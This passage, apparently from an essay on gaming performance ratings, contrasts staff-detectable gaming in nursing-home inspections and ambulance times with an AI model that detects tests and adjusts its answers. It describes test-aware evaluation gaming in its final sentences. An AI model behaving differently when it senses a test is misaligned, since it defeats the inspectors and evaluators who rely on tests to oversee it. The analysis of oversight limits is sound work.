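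In all three older schemes, someone had to decide to game the rating, and other people usually knew. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely finish a visit without a useful tip-off from a member of staff. Altered ambulance response times left a visible jump in the data at eight minutes. A developer that tunes its model to the weights has employees who might talk. But if the model itself has learned the rule and adjusts its answers when it detects a test, the records will be accurate and nobody at the company may know, so an inspector could interview every employee and still miss it.
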